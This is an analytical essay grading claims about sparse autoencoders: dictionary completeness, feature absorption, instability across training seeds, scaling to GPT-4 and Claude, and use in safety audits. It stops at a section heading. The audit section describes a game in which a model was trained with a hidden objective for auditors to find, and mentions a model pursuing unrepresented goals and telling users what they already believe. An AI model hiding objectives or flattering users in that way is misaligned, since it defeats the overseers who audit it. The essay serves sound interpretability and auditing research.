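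If the remainder consisted only of rare features, it should shrink towards zero as dictionaries grow. OpenAI's researchers had already found that their error was best described by a curve that levels off above zero. To find out why, Engels and colleagues took existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations, and fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the SAE's error from the activation itself. They then measured what was still unexplained:

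$$\text{nonlinear error}=1-R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}}+B\mathbf{x}\big)$$

As before, $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. $R^2$ is the share of variance explained. If an SAE explains 70% of the variance and the linear map recovers half of the remaining 30%, the nonlinear error is 15% of the variance.

The linear map recovered about half of the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The recovered part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably contains features that a larger SAE would learn. The team also compared the remaining, nonlinear error across SAEs of equal sparsity whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. It stayed about the same in the middle layers of the Gemma models and fell somewhat in other layers.

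The team then trained new SAEs on each half separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These small differences suggest that the nonlinear half contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't rule out that it contains some. Adding the nonlinear half back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as expected for its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

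Engels and colleagues concluded that SAEs could still be made "better, not just bigger". A stronger encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5%, though it barely changed the nonlinear part. SAEs on earlier components of the model could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so a researcher can find some of what one SAE misses by looking at several. The flat line weakens the case for the simplest plan for getting a complete dictionary, which was to keep making dictionaries larger. It doesn't prove that a complete dictionary is impossible, because it is an extrapolation from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

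### Splitting and absorption

Even if size were no obstacle, a reviewer would have to know what counts as one entry on the list. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether SAEs have latents for the first letter of a word, gives a simpler example. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues didn't think this did much harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and can be combined into a single "starts with L" detector.

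They were much more worried about a related problem that they named feature absorption. To see how it arises, suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0). The activation for "short" is (1, 1), because the word also starts with S. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

| Dictionary directions | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short", before multiplying by λ |
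|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | first latent at 1 | both latents at 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | first latent at 1 | second latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

A person would want the top row, but training favours the bottom row because its penalty is lower. The bottom row requires the first latent to stay off for "short". The encoder can do this by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The first latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it misses "short" without any sign that something is wrong.

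Chanin and colleagues found this case in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. One latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent pointed weakly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the first. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Switching off the second latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the team removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore used the fact that "short" starts with S, and a reviewer who relied on the first latent would have missed this.

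The team also proved, for a simple setting in which one feature occurs only together with another, that absorption lowers the training loss. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity only partly reduced it. The team studied first letters because the right answer is always known. But many concepts are nested in the same way, since every greyhound is a dog and every threat is a statement, so the problem probably extends beyond spelling.

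Defenders can reply that absorption has a known cause, which is a good start toward fixing it. Researchers have since designed SAEs for nested concepts. One, *Tree SAE* (2026), is meant to learn hierarchies of features, and its evaluation includes the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues introduced.

### Whether two runs give the same list

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered a model's true features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, in the way that made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both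 the encoder and the decoder. (A similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Its matching rule used the same threshold but was looser, because it compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same partner. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes, also by their decoder directions.

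| Study | What differed | Model and number of latents | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2, 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | Size | GPT-2, 1,536 compared with 768 | 57% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because the models, SAEs and matching rules differ, but Paulo and Belrose found that within a single model, larger dictionaries overlapped less. Training more SAEs didn't produce a full list either. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A reviewer with one list would therefore miss sensible entries from another.

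Part of the disagreement comes from the type of SAE. The older ReLU type, which Bricken and colleagues used, is more consistent, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. The low figures come mostly from the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, almost all latents of a ReLU SAE reappeared, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

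Gerasimov and colleagues also offer the best defence of SAEs on this point. In their main experiment, about half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable tenth mattered little. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire. Each run's unstable latents, taken together, also covered nearly the same region of activation space, so the runs seem to have divided the same region differently.

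They used synthetic data to check that this could happen. Of the 100 features in the data, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane had not changed.

This should reassure someone who wants to know how a model usually works, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to rule out a danger, because a dangerous feature that is active in one in a million conversations would also have a small average effect. Longer training doesn't solve the problem either, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) states the general point that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

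### New latents or merely finer ones

The disagreement between lists of different sizes would matter less if the larger list were the smaller one plus whatever it had missed. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

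Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, and adding latents of this kind to the smaller SAE tended to improve it. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE made larger errors on text where this latent was active, so it had missed something. This supports the idea that adding latents brings an SAE closer to a complete list of features.

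But some of the other latents in larger SAEs were combinations of several latents from smaller ones. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, so the larger SAE produces a longer but less accurate list of the model's six features.

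To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts listed for the Einstein latent may not fully describe it.

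Completeness and uniqueness therefore trade off. Adding latents fills some gaps, but it also produces more combinations and less agreement between seeds. Leask and colleagues advised researchers to choose whichever size suits the task. They weren't sure whether a single correct set of units exists, and they noted that they had studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also thought SAEs were useful as a practical way to divide up activations. Both positions are reasonable, but neither is compatible with the expectation that researchers could go through "all the features".

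### What the labels miss

As in the 2023 studies, one language model writes the labels and another judges them. Later studies usually give the judge one of two tasks. In detection, the judge identifies which of several passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the latent fires on those words.

Paulo and Belrose used detection to score the labels of latents in two Pythia SAEs, testing each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Guessing would score about 0.5, so most labels are informative, but few are good enough to rely on.

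These tests are also poor at catching false negatives, where the concept is present but the latent doesn't fire. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains a concept, and its latent fires on only half of those passages. Among passages where the latent is inactive, about one in 2,000 contains the concept. If a judge sees 100 of these, picked at random, then in about 19 tests out of 20 none will contain the concept, and the latent will lose no points for missing half of its cases. The failure to fire on "short" is this kind of error, and it would be far more serious in a latent labelled "deception".

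Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They had good evidence that the concept was present when their chosen latents fired strongly. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, because it is difficult to collect text about a concept without bias. They also pointed out that a latent that seems to miss examples may represent something more specific than its label, in which case the label is wrong. As a basic check, they showed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one latent, which they had picked because it was easy to interpret.

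High scores can also be a poor guide to what a model has learned, a worry that Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network had already raised. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

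The scoring method was working. When Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random noise in place of each word, scores fell close to chance. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so an SAE can find the same kind of easily labelled single-word latents as in the shuffled network. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in random models. SAEs therefore seem to find learned structure in trained models, but the usual scores don't measure it.

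Stability may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many labels still scored well. A team could therefore train SAEs with several seeds and use stability to filter out latents that reveal little about the trained model. But this would also remove some latents that capture real parts of the model, because SAEs can divide up those parts differently each time.

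### Whether there is a list to find

The objections so far have concerned the quality of the list. In an August 2024 essay, Lewis Smith, speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, questioned whether a model consists of listable features at all. He distinguished two ideas that people often confuse. The weaker idea is that models represent many things as directions in activation space, which he considered well supported. The stronger idea is that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. Enumerative safety depends on the stronger idea, which he thought was probably false.

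One of his reasons was that there may be no natural set of simple concepts. It isn't obvious whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds, and SAEs of different sizes will divide it differently. Another was that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. A loop counter, for example, is important to a program but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who tried to label it by looking at the inputs that make it large would fail.

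His deepest objection, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program might prefer one move to another because a search through thousands of continuations favoured it. The program contains the result of the search, but it may have no part that represents why the move is better. Similarly, an animal can behave as if it were trying to spread its genes without representing that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a reviewer could read an accurate label for every direction in the model without finding the goal.

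This argument also weakens the London test. The test works only if Claude needs a direction for a borough in order to know about it. Otherwise, Claude could name a borough that has no latent without the dictionary having missed anything, because the knowledge might be spread across the parts of the model that produce the answer. Defenders of SAEs could take this as good news, since their dictionaries may be less incomplete than they look. But it would be worse for enumerative safety, because no dictionary of directions could capture that knowledge.

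Smith's chess example shows that such systems are possible, but not that language models are among them, and Smith would have been fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside one. He also wasn't sure that any individual researcher firmly held the stronger idea. Templeton and colleagues didn't insist on it, since they doubted that "all the features" was the right frame. Smith thought SAEs could still find examples of worrying things inside a model, but he doubted that they could guarantee there were no others.

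The problem is more concrete for features that have a shape. Earlier research had found that some language models represent certain concepts in a circle. Leask and colleagues mention an example in GPT-2, where a group of SAE latents forms a cycle when it rebuilds the activations for weekday names. Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite plausible that models contain features with several dimensions.

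An SAE can describe a circle only by placing separate directions around it. Suppose the circle has a radius of one, the latents are evenly spaced, and only one can be active at a time. The average squared error is about 0.065 with 7 latents, 0.017 with 14, and 0.004 with 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but it never reaches zero, so a larger dictionary can always lower its error by putting more latents on the circle. Each latent then responds to a narrower range, and a reviewer might mistake it for a new discovery, even though the circle is the same and two numbers are enough to describe any point on it. Turning all the directions by the same angle also gives an equally good set, so no single set is correct, and training with different seeds need not produce the same one.

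This would explain a good part of the splitting and the disagreement between runs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid SAE descriptions, so differences between seeds are to be expected. Gerasimov and colleagues say their own results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

On this view, SAEs can still recover a lot. The weekday latents trace the circle when viewed as a group, and the SAEs trained on synthetic data found the right plane even when they couldn't find the individual features in it. Researchers would have to work out which latents belong together and study each group as one object. That is a sensible research programme, but it would produce a set of shapes that each need separate investigation, instead of a list that a reviewer can read line by line.

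### The grades

The strong listing claim is not met. Failing any one of the three conditions would be enough for this grade. Even on a generous reading of the London test, Leask et al. and Engels et al. found, by quite different methods, that dictionaries leave out information the model uses. Separate runs give lists that only partly overlap, and the usual label scores barely reflect the cases a latent misses.

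The weak claim is partly met. Most latents in the smaller dictionaries have labels that predict their activity better than chance, and in Claude 3 Sonnet a random sample of latents was clearly easier to interpret than a random sample of neurons. But most latents in the largest Claude dictionary never fired in the test, so they could not be interpreted, and OpenAI reported that many of its latents were hard to understand. The scores that support the claim can also be just as high for an untrained model.

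The weak grade would rise to "met" if outside researchers took a random sample of working latents from a production model and found that more than half had accurate labels. They would have to test the labels on passages chosen because they contain the concept, not because the latent fires on them, and use a randomly initialised model as a control.

The strong grade would need much more. Outsiders would have to choose the concepts in advance, including rare ones, and find nearly all of them in the dictionary. Independent runs would have to give the same list, or lists that someone can translate into one another. A list of groups or shapes could also count if it repeated across runs and accounted for almost everything the model does. Gerasimov and colleagues' results make this look more achievable than a list of single latents. To answer Smith, the list would also have to predict what the model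 does on inputs nobody has tried, because a dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still have no entry for a goal the model pursues without representing it.

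## Grading the claim that the method would scale to frontier models

A dictionary with gaps could still be useful if researchers can build one for the models people use. In 2023 nobody had shown that they could, since that year's two studies used only very small models. The weak scaling claim is that SAEs trained on production models give interpretable latents. The strong claim adds that only engineering work remains before researchers can understand those models.

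### The first large runs

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using in May 2024. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, which the team used to rate latents. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The share of dead latents, those never active in a sample of ten million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones.

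Outsiders can't tell how much compute it took to apply sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some of its plots for safety and competitive reasons.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) described OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4. It had 16 million latents, and OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from one layer five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead by the test Anthropic used.

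Two fairly simple changes produced this large improvement. Without them, up to 90% of latents died. The first change was to start each latent's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its dictionary entry. The second was to add a training goal that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Without this goal, training can't improve a dead latent, because small changes to its weights don't affect the loss.

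Gao and colleagues also used a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents directly. Its loss therefore needs no sparsity penalty, which is what made the older loss favour slightly low values, such as 4.95 over 5 in the toy example. One limitation is that they trained the SAE on GPT-4's activations from only 64 tokens of text at a time, which they thought might be too short for the model's most interesting behaviour to appear.

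Google DeepMind aimed for breadth with the first Gemma Scope, training SAEs on every layer and sub-layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and on selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. These models are much smaller than frontier models, but outsiders can download the models and the SAEs and check the results.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were part of a larger set of runs in which Templeton and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the amount of training. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The best way to use more compute was to increase both the dictionary size and the training data, with the dictionary growing slightly faster. The team used this pattern to decide how long to train the 34-million-latent SAE. Such patterns,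 called scaling laws, let a company estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it.

Gao and colleagues published a formula for GPT-4 that gives the error of a fully trained SAE from its number of latents, $n$, and the number active per token, $k$. With 32 active latents, it reduces to approximately:

$$L(n)\approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20$$

Here $L$ is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't. Putting in different sizes gives:

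| Latents | Error that still shrinks | Error that stays | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any SAE the team trained, so their exact figures are unreliable. But they cover the billions to trillions of features that OpenAI guessed a full map might take. If the curve held that far, a trillion latents would still leave over a fifth of the variance unexplained. Allowing 128 active latents per token lowers the fixed part only to about 0.18.

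Reducing the part of the error that does shrink also takes a lot of compute. Halving it takes about 70 times as many latents. In the GPT-4 runs, the number of tokens needed for full training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times larger needs about 6 times as many tokens. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.30. If compute grows with the product of latents and tokens, as Templeton and colleagues describe, that step takes about 100 times as much compute.

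*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar rate for SAEs applied to text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text, in this case a scientific abstract. Doubling the dictionary cut the error by 8 to 12%. In the formula for GPT-4, doubling it cuts the shrinking part of the error by about 11%.

The activations of larger language models are harder for SAEs to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of different sizes built like GPT-4, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Dictionaries therefore have to grow with the models to keep the error from rising.

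OpenAI's team wasn't sure why some error should remain no matter how large the dictionary was. One explanation they suggested was unstructured noise in the activations. If so, the leftover error might not matter much, because there would be nothing in it to understand. But Engels and colleagues later found that the part of the error that didn't depend on dictionary size affected smaller models' predictions about as much as one would expect, so it probably isn't all harmless.

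A smooth curve also doesn't show that an SAE is discovering features. With the weekday circle, the error kept falling even though there was nothing new to find. Gao and colleagues made the related point that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a separate entry for each, and would be useless.

### What a tenth of GPT-4's compute means

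Variance is hard to interpret because a small part of an activation can greatly affect the model's output. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

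The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The two figures sound contradictory, but a made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose GPT-4's loss is 2.00, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.24, and setting the activations to zero raises GPT-4's loss to 15. If the reconstruction gives a loss of 2.24, the older measure is:

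$$\frac{15-2.24}{15-2.00}\approx 98.2\%$$

Both measures describe the same 0.24 increase in loss. It looks small on the older measure because zeroing the activations ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the lost performance. Measured in compute, the increase looks large because the last small improvements in a model's loss take a great deal of compute to achieve.

The 10% figure means that the part the SAE missed is large enough to contain everything GPT-4 gained from the last tenfold increase in compute. It doesn't mean that the SAE captured only a tenth of what GPT-4 knows, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute would share most of that knowledge. Nor does it mean that GPT-4 with the reconstruction behaves like the smaller model. Two models with the same average loss can make quite different mistakes, so the damaged GPT-4 may have kept some of its most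 advanced abilities and lost some simple ones.

The number also makes the method look better than it is. It covers a single layer, and errors would probably build up if someone replaced many layers at once. It also fully counts the contribution of latents that no person has interpreted.

Gao and colleagues tried to remove that second advantage in an experiment on GPT-2 small. They described each latent by simple patterns of tokens, used the patterns to predict when the latent fires, and rebuilt the activations from the predictions alone, so the model could use only what the descriptions covered. The descriptions explained more of GPT-2 small than pairs of adjacent tokens could. That is a low bar, but the patterns were too simple to describe abstract latents. Results improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. This is some of the best evidence for the strong claim, because it suggests that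 bigger dictionaries can improve understanding as well as reconstruction. However, it comes from a much weaker model that was five years old at the time.

### Dictionaries for later models

Anthropic continued to use SAEs on much more capable models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) lists SAE features among the interpretability methods that Anthropic experimented with in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE for a layer about two thirds of the way through that model. Anthropic trained the SAE on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

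Developers may have used sparse autoencoders on frontier models other than these two and Claude 3 Sonnet without mentioning it. It is unclear from the GPT-4 paper whether OpenAI built dictionaries for its later models. Google DeepMind's releases for Gemma are no evidence of whether it built any for Gemini, its commercial model family.

Outsiders can't run the dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4 on new text, because that requires the models' private activations. OpenAI published a tool for browsing the GPT-4 latents, but it released working SAEs only for GPT-2 small. Anyone who wants to test a claim independently has to use an open model.

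The range of open models with dictionaries has grown a lot. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as in the five models combined. Much of that total comes from many alternative dictionaries for the same layers. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

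In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope*, which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Most of the SAEs are for base models, which have not been post-trained, but one set is for the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The team reported that almost all of its SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

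| Model | Layers covered | Largest dictionary | Active latents per token | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One, in the middle | 34 million | Under 300 on average | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | One, late in the model | 16 million | A number fixed by the team | OpenAI |
| Gemma 3, up to 27B | All | 1 million, at four layers per model | 10 to 150 | Anyone |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | All | 128,000 | 50 or 100 | Anyone |

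Outside researchers have also released dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used public dictionaries, including ones for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The largest dictionary in the table, the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, is also the oldest, and Qwen's largest has about 1/250 as many latents. Anyone who expected ever larger dictionaries to produce a complete list of features would not have planned this. However, covering every layer is a sensible use of compute for teams that want to follow a computation from start to finish, and a small dictionary is easier for others to download and use.

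### What engineering solved

Anthropic's recruitment post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) gives the clearest account of the practical work. One of its two examples is shuffling. Neighbouring activations come from the same text, so researchers have to shuffle them before training, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from their order. This is trivial when the data fit in one machine's memory, but by the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had 100 terabytes to shuffle.

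The team had split the shuffling among many machines, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled result. This took hours at first, and later days. In the new method, each machine reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, a hundred files. The first files from all the machines together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. Each of these groups still needs shuffling, but it is a hundred times smaller than the original dataset. If a group is too big for one machine, the team repeats the process on it. After this change, the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

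The second example was finding text that activates each of millions of latents, so that people can inspect it. That is also a problem of organising data rather than understanding models. The team acknowledged that the shuffling problem was neither new nor cutting-edge.

Essentially the same method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, and larger runs improved predictably. This fits the narrow reading of Anthropic's 2023 sentence, that the next obstacle was the work of running SAEs on a large model. Better training also reduced the problem of dead latents, for which OpenAI published a better figure within weeks.

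The post is weaker evidence for the broad reading. Anthropic wrote it to attract engineers, so it had an incentive to stress engineering. Even so, Anthropic called engineering only "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress in interpretability, a weaker claim than calling it the next primary obstacle. The team also said it treats research and engineering as inseparable. If they are, the contrast between them in the 2023 sentence was never very clear.

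### What larger dictionaries left unsolved

If the remaining problems were only in engineering, better SAEs should have led to better understanding. Anthropic tested this soon after OpenAI's paper appeared and reported the results in informal research notes. It compared its standard SAEs with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, another new design, which avoids making latents' values too small. Both new types reconstructed activations much better at the same sparsity. A team member then scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the SAEs in how consistent or complex their latents were.

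The large gain in reconstruction produced no visible gain in interpretability, but it was encouraging that the latents had not become worse. An earlier Anthropic experiment had improved the usual metrics while making latents harder to interpret, although the team later thought it might have judged that method too harshly. A sample of 100 latents spread over several SAEs could easily miss a small difference, and a method can help without making each latent easier to interpret. Anthropic concluded more broadly that its evaluations did not "get to the heart of what we care about", such as whether SAEs help people debug a model.

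More than a year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reported that there was still no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, wider SAEs with more active latents reconstructed activations better, with little effect on how interpretable the latents were.

Gao and colleagues had found more encouraging results on GPT-2 small. In tests covering 61 classification tasks, larger dictionaries were generally more likely to contain a single latent that matched a known concept. Their latents also tended to have more focused effects on the model's output. So larger dictionaries can be better in ways that the training loss doesn't measure directly. But these tests concern individual latents, and a person can have millions of good latents without understanding how a model uses them.

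Features spread over several layers were a scientific problem first, because someone had to invent new methods before engineers could scale them up. Templeton and colleagues didn't know how to solve the problem in May 2024, and a bigger SAE on one layer would not have helped. Anthropic's researchers then proposed new kinds of dictionary, which McDougall and colleagues adopted. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. A transcoder predicts the output of one component of a layer from its input, so it describes a step of the computation instead of a single activation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together.

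Dictionaries that span several layers are hard to scale because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues split the parameters among many machines and used code that skips inactive latents. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, their multi-layer dictionaries cover just four layers.

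It is also unclear how much these new dictionaries add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". If that is correct, some of the effort has gone into recovering units that researchers could have read directly from the model.

The priorities of Google DeepMind's team had changed too. McDougall and colleagues were less excited about inventing new SAE designs than about tracing large circuits and finding out why models behave strangely. Their list of open problems includes whether SAEs beat simple baselines, whether the "dark matter" of features that aren't directions can be found at all, and how much SAEs miss. In 2023 one could have hoped that larger runs would settle the last question, but it was still open after two years and a trillion parameters.

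### The grades

The weak scaling claim is met. Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on production models and found many interpretable latents, and Google DeepMind and the Qwen team did the same for large families of open models. Anthropic kept using the method on models far more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet. This claim is easier to meet than the weak listing claim because it requires only a useful number of interpretable latents, not a majority. The worry that SAEs would work only on toy models was reasonable in 2023 but turned out to be wrong.

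The strong claim does not hold. Some scientific problems became engineering problems, and the 2024 results on GPT-2 small suggest that larger dictionaries improve more than reconstruction. But part of the error in OpenAI's formula doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow, bigger models are harder to describe, and researchers still don't agree on how to tell whether one dictionary is better than another. Dictionaries also still miss concepts, and their latents change between training runs.

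Nobody has published results from a billion-latent SAE on a frontier model, so a defender could say that companies never tried hard enough. Such a run might hold surprises, but by OpenAI's formula it would lower the error only from 0.30 to 0.25, and it would take roughly 900 times the compute of the 16-million-latent SAE if training data grew at the same rate. A company that declined to pay for that run would be waiting for a better method rather than neglecting the engineering.

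## Grading the claim that features would support safety audits

Companies can train SAEs on their largest models, but that matters for safety only if the results help somebody judge a model. An auditor may want to find a problem nobody has thought of, confirm a suspected one, or show that a particular problem is absent.

The weak audit claim requires only that features help an auditor find or confirm a problem, while the strong claim requires that they help show a problem is absent. To find an unknown problem, an auditor needs one good lead. Nine useless leads out of ten do little harm if a person can check them quickly, and a dictionary that lacks half of what matters may still reveal some of the other half. To confirm a suspected problem, the auditor needs a latent that matches it, and must show that changing this latent changes the behaviour while changing unrelated latents doesn't. Showing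 that a problem is absent is much harder, because it takes a dictionary that would have contained the problem if it existed.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025, describes a game for testing auditing methods. Researchers hid an objective in a model, and teams with different access to the model tried to discover it.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, later wrote on LessWrong that semantic search had proved a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, so an auditor with the training data can look for text about a suspected behavior without examining the model's activations. Marks listed this among several tasks where SAEs had at first looked like the best available technique, but a simpler method then did well.

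He mainly concluded that interpretability as a whole is less needed than he had thought, because training data had proved easier to understand without it. He didn't count the result against SAEs in particular. That is fair to SAEs, but it makes little difference to a developer choosing a tool.

Semantic search is also limited because outside auditors rarely have a company's training data, and that data may contain little evidence of some bad habits. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model receives a score for each answer it produces, so there may be no document that describes the habit the scores encourage.

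In the same discussion, Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He put more weight on cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might be telling people what it thinks is correct or what they already think is correct. These are hard to tell apart from the answers alone, and he thought interpretability might separate them. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common in practice, since a developer willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead use that effort to create the missing data. Neither had a worked case on a deployed model.

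### The toxic persona latent

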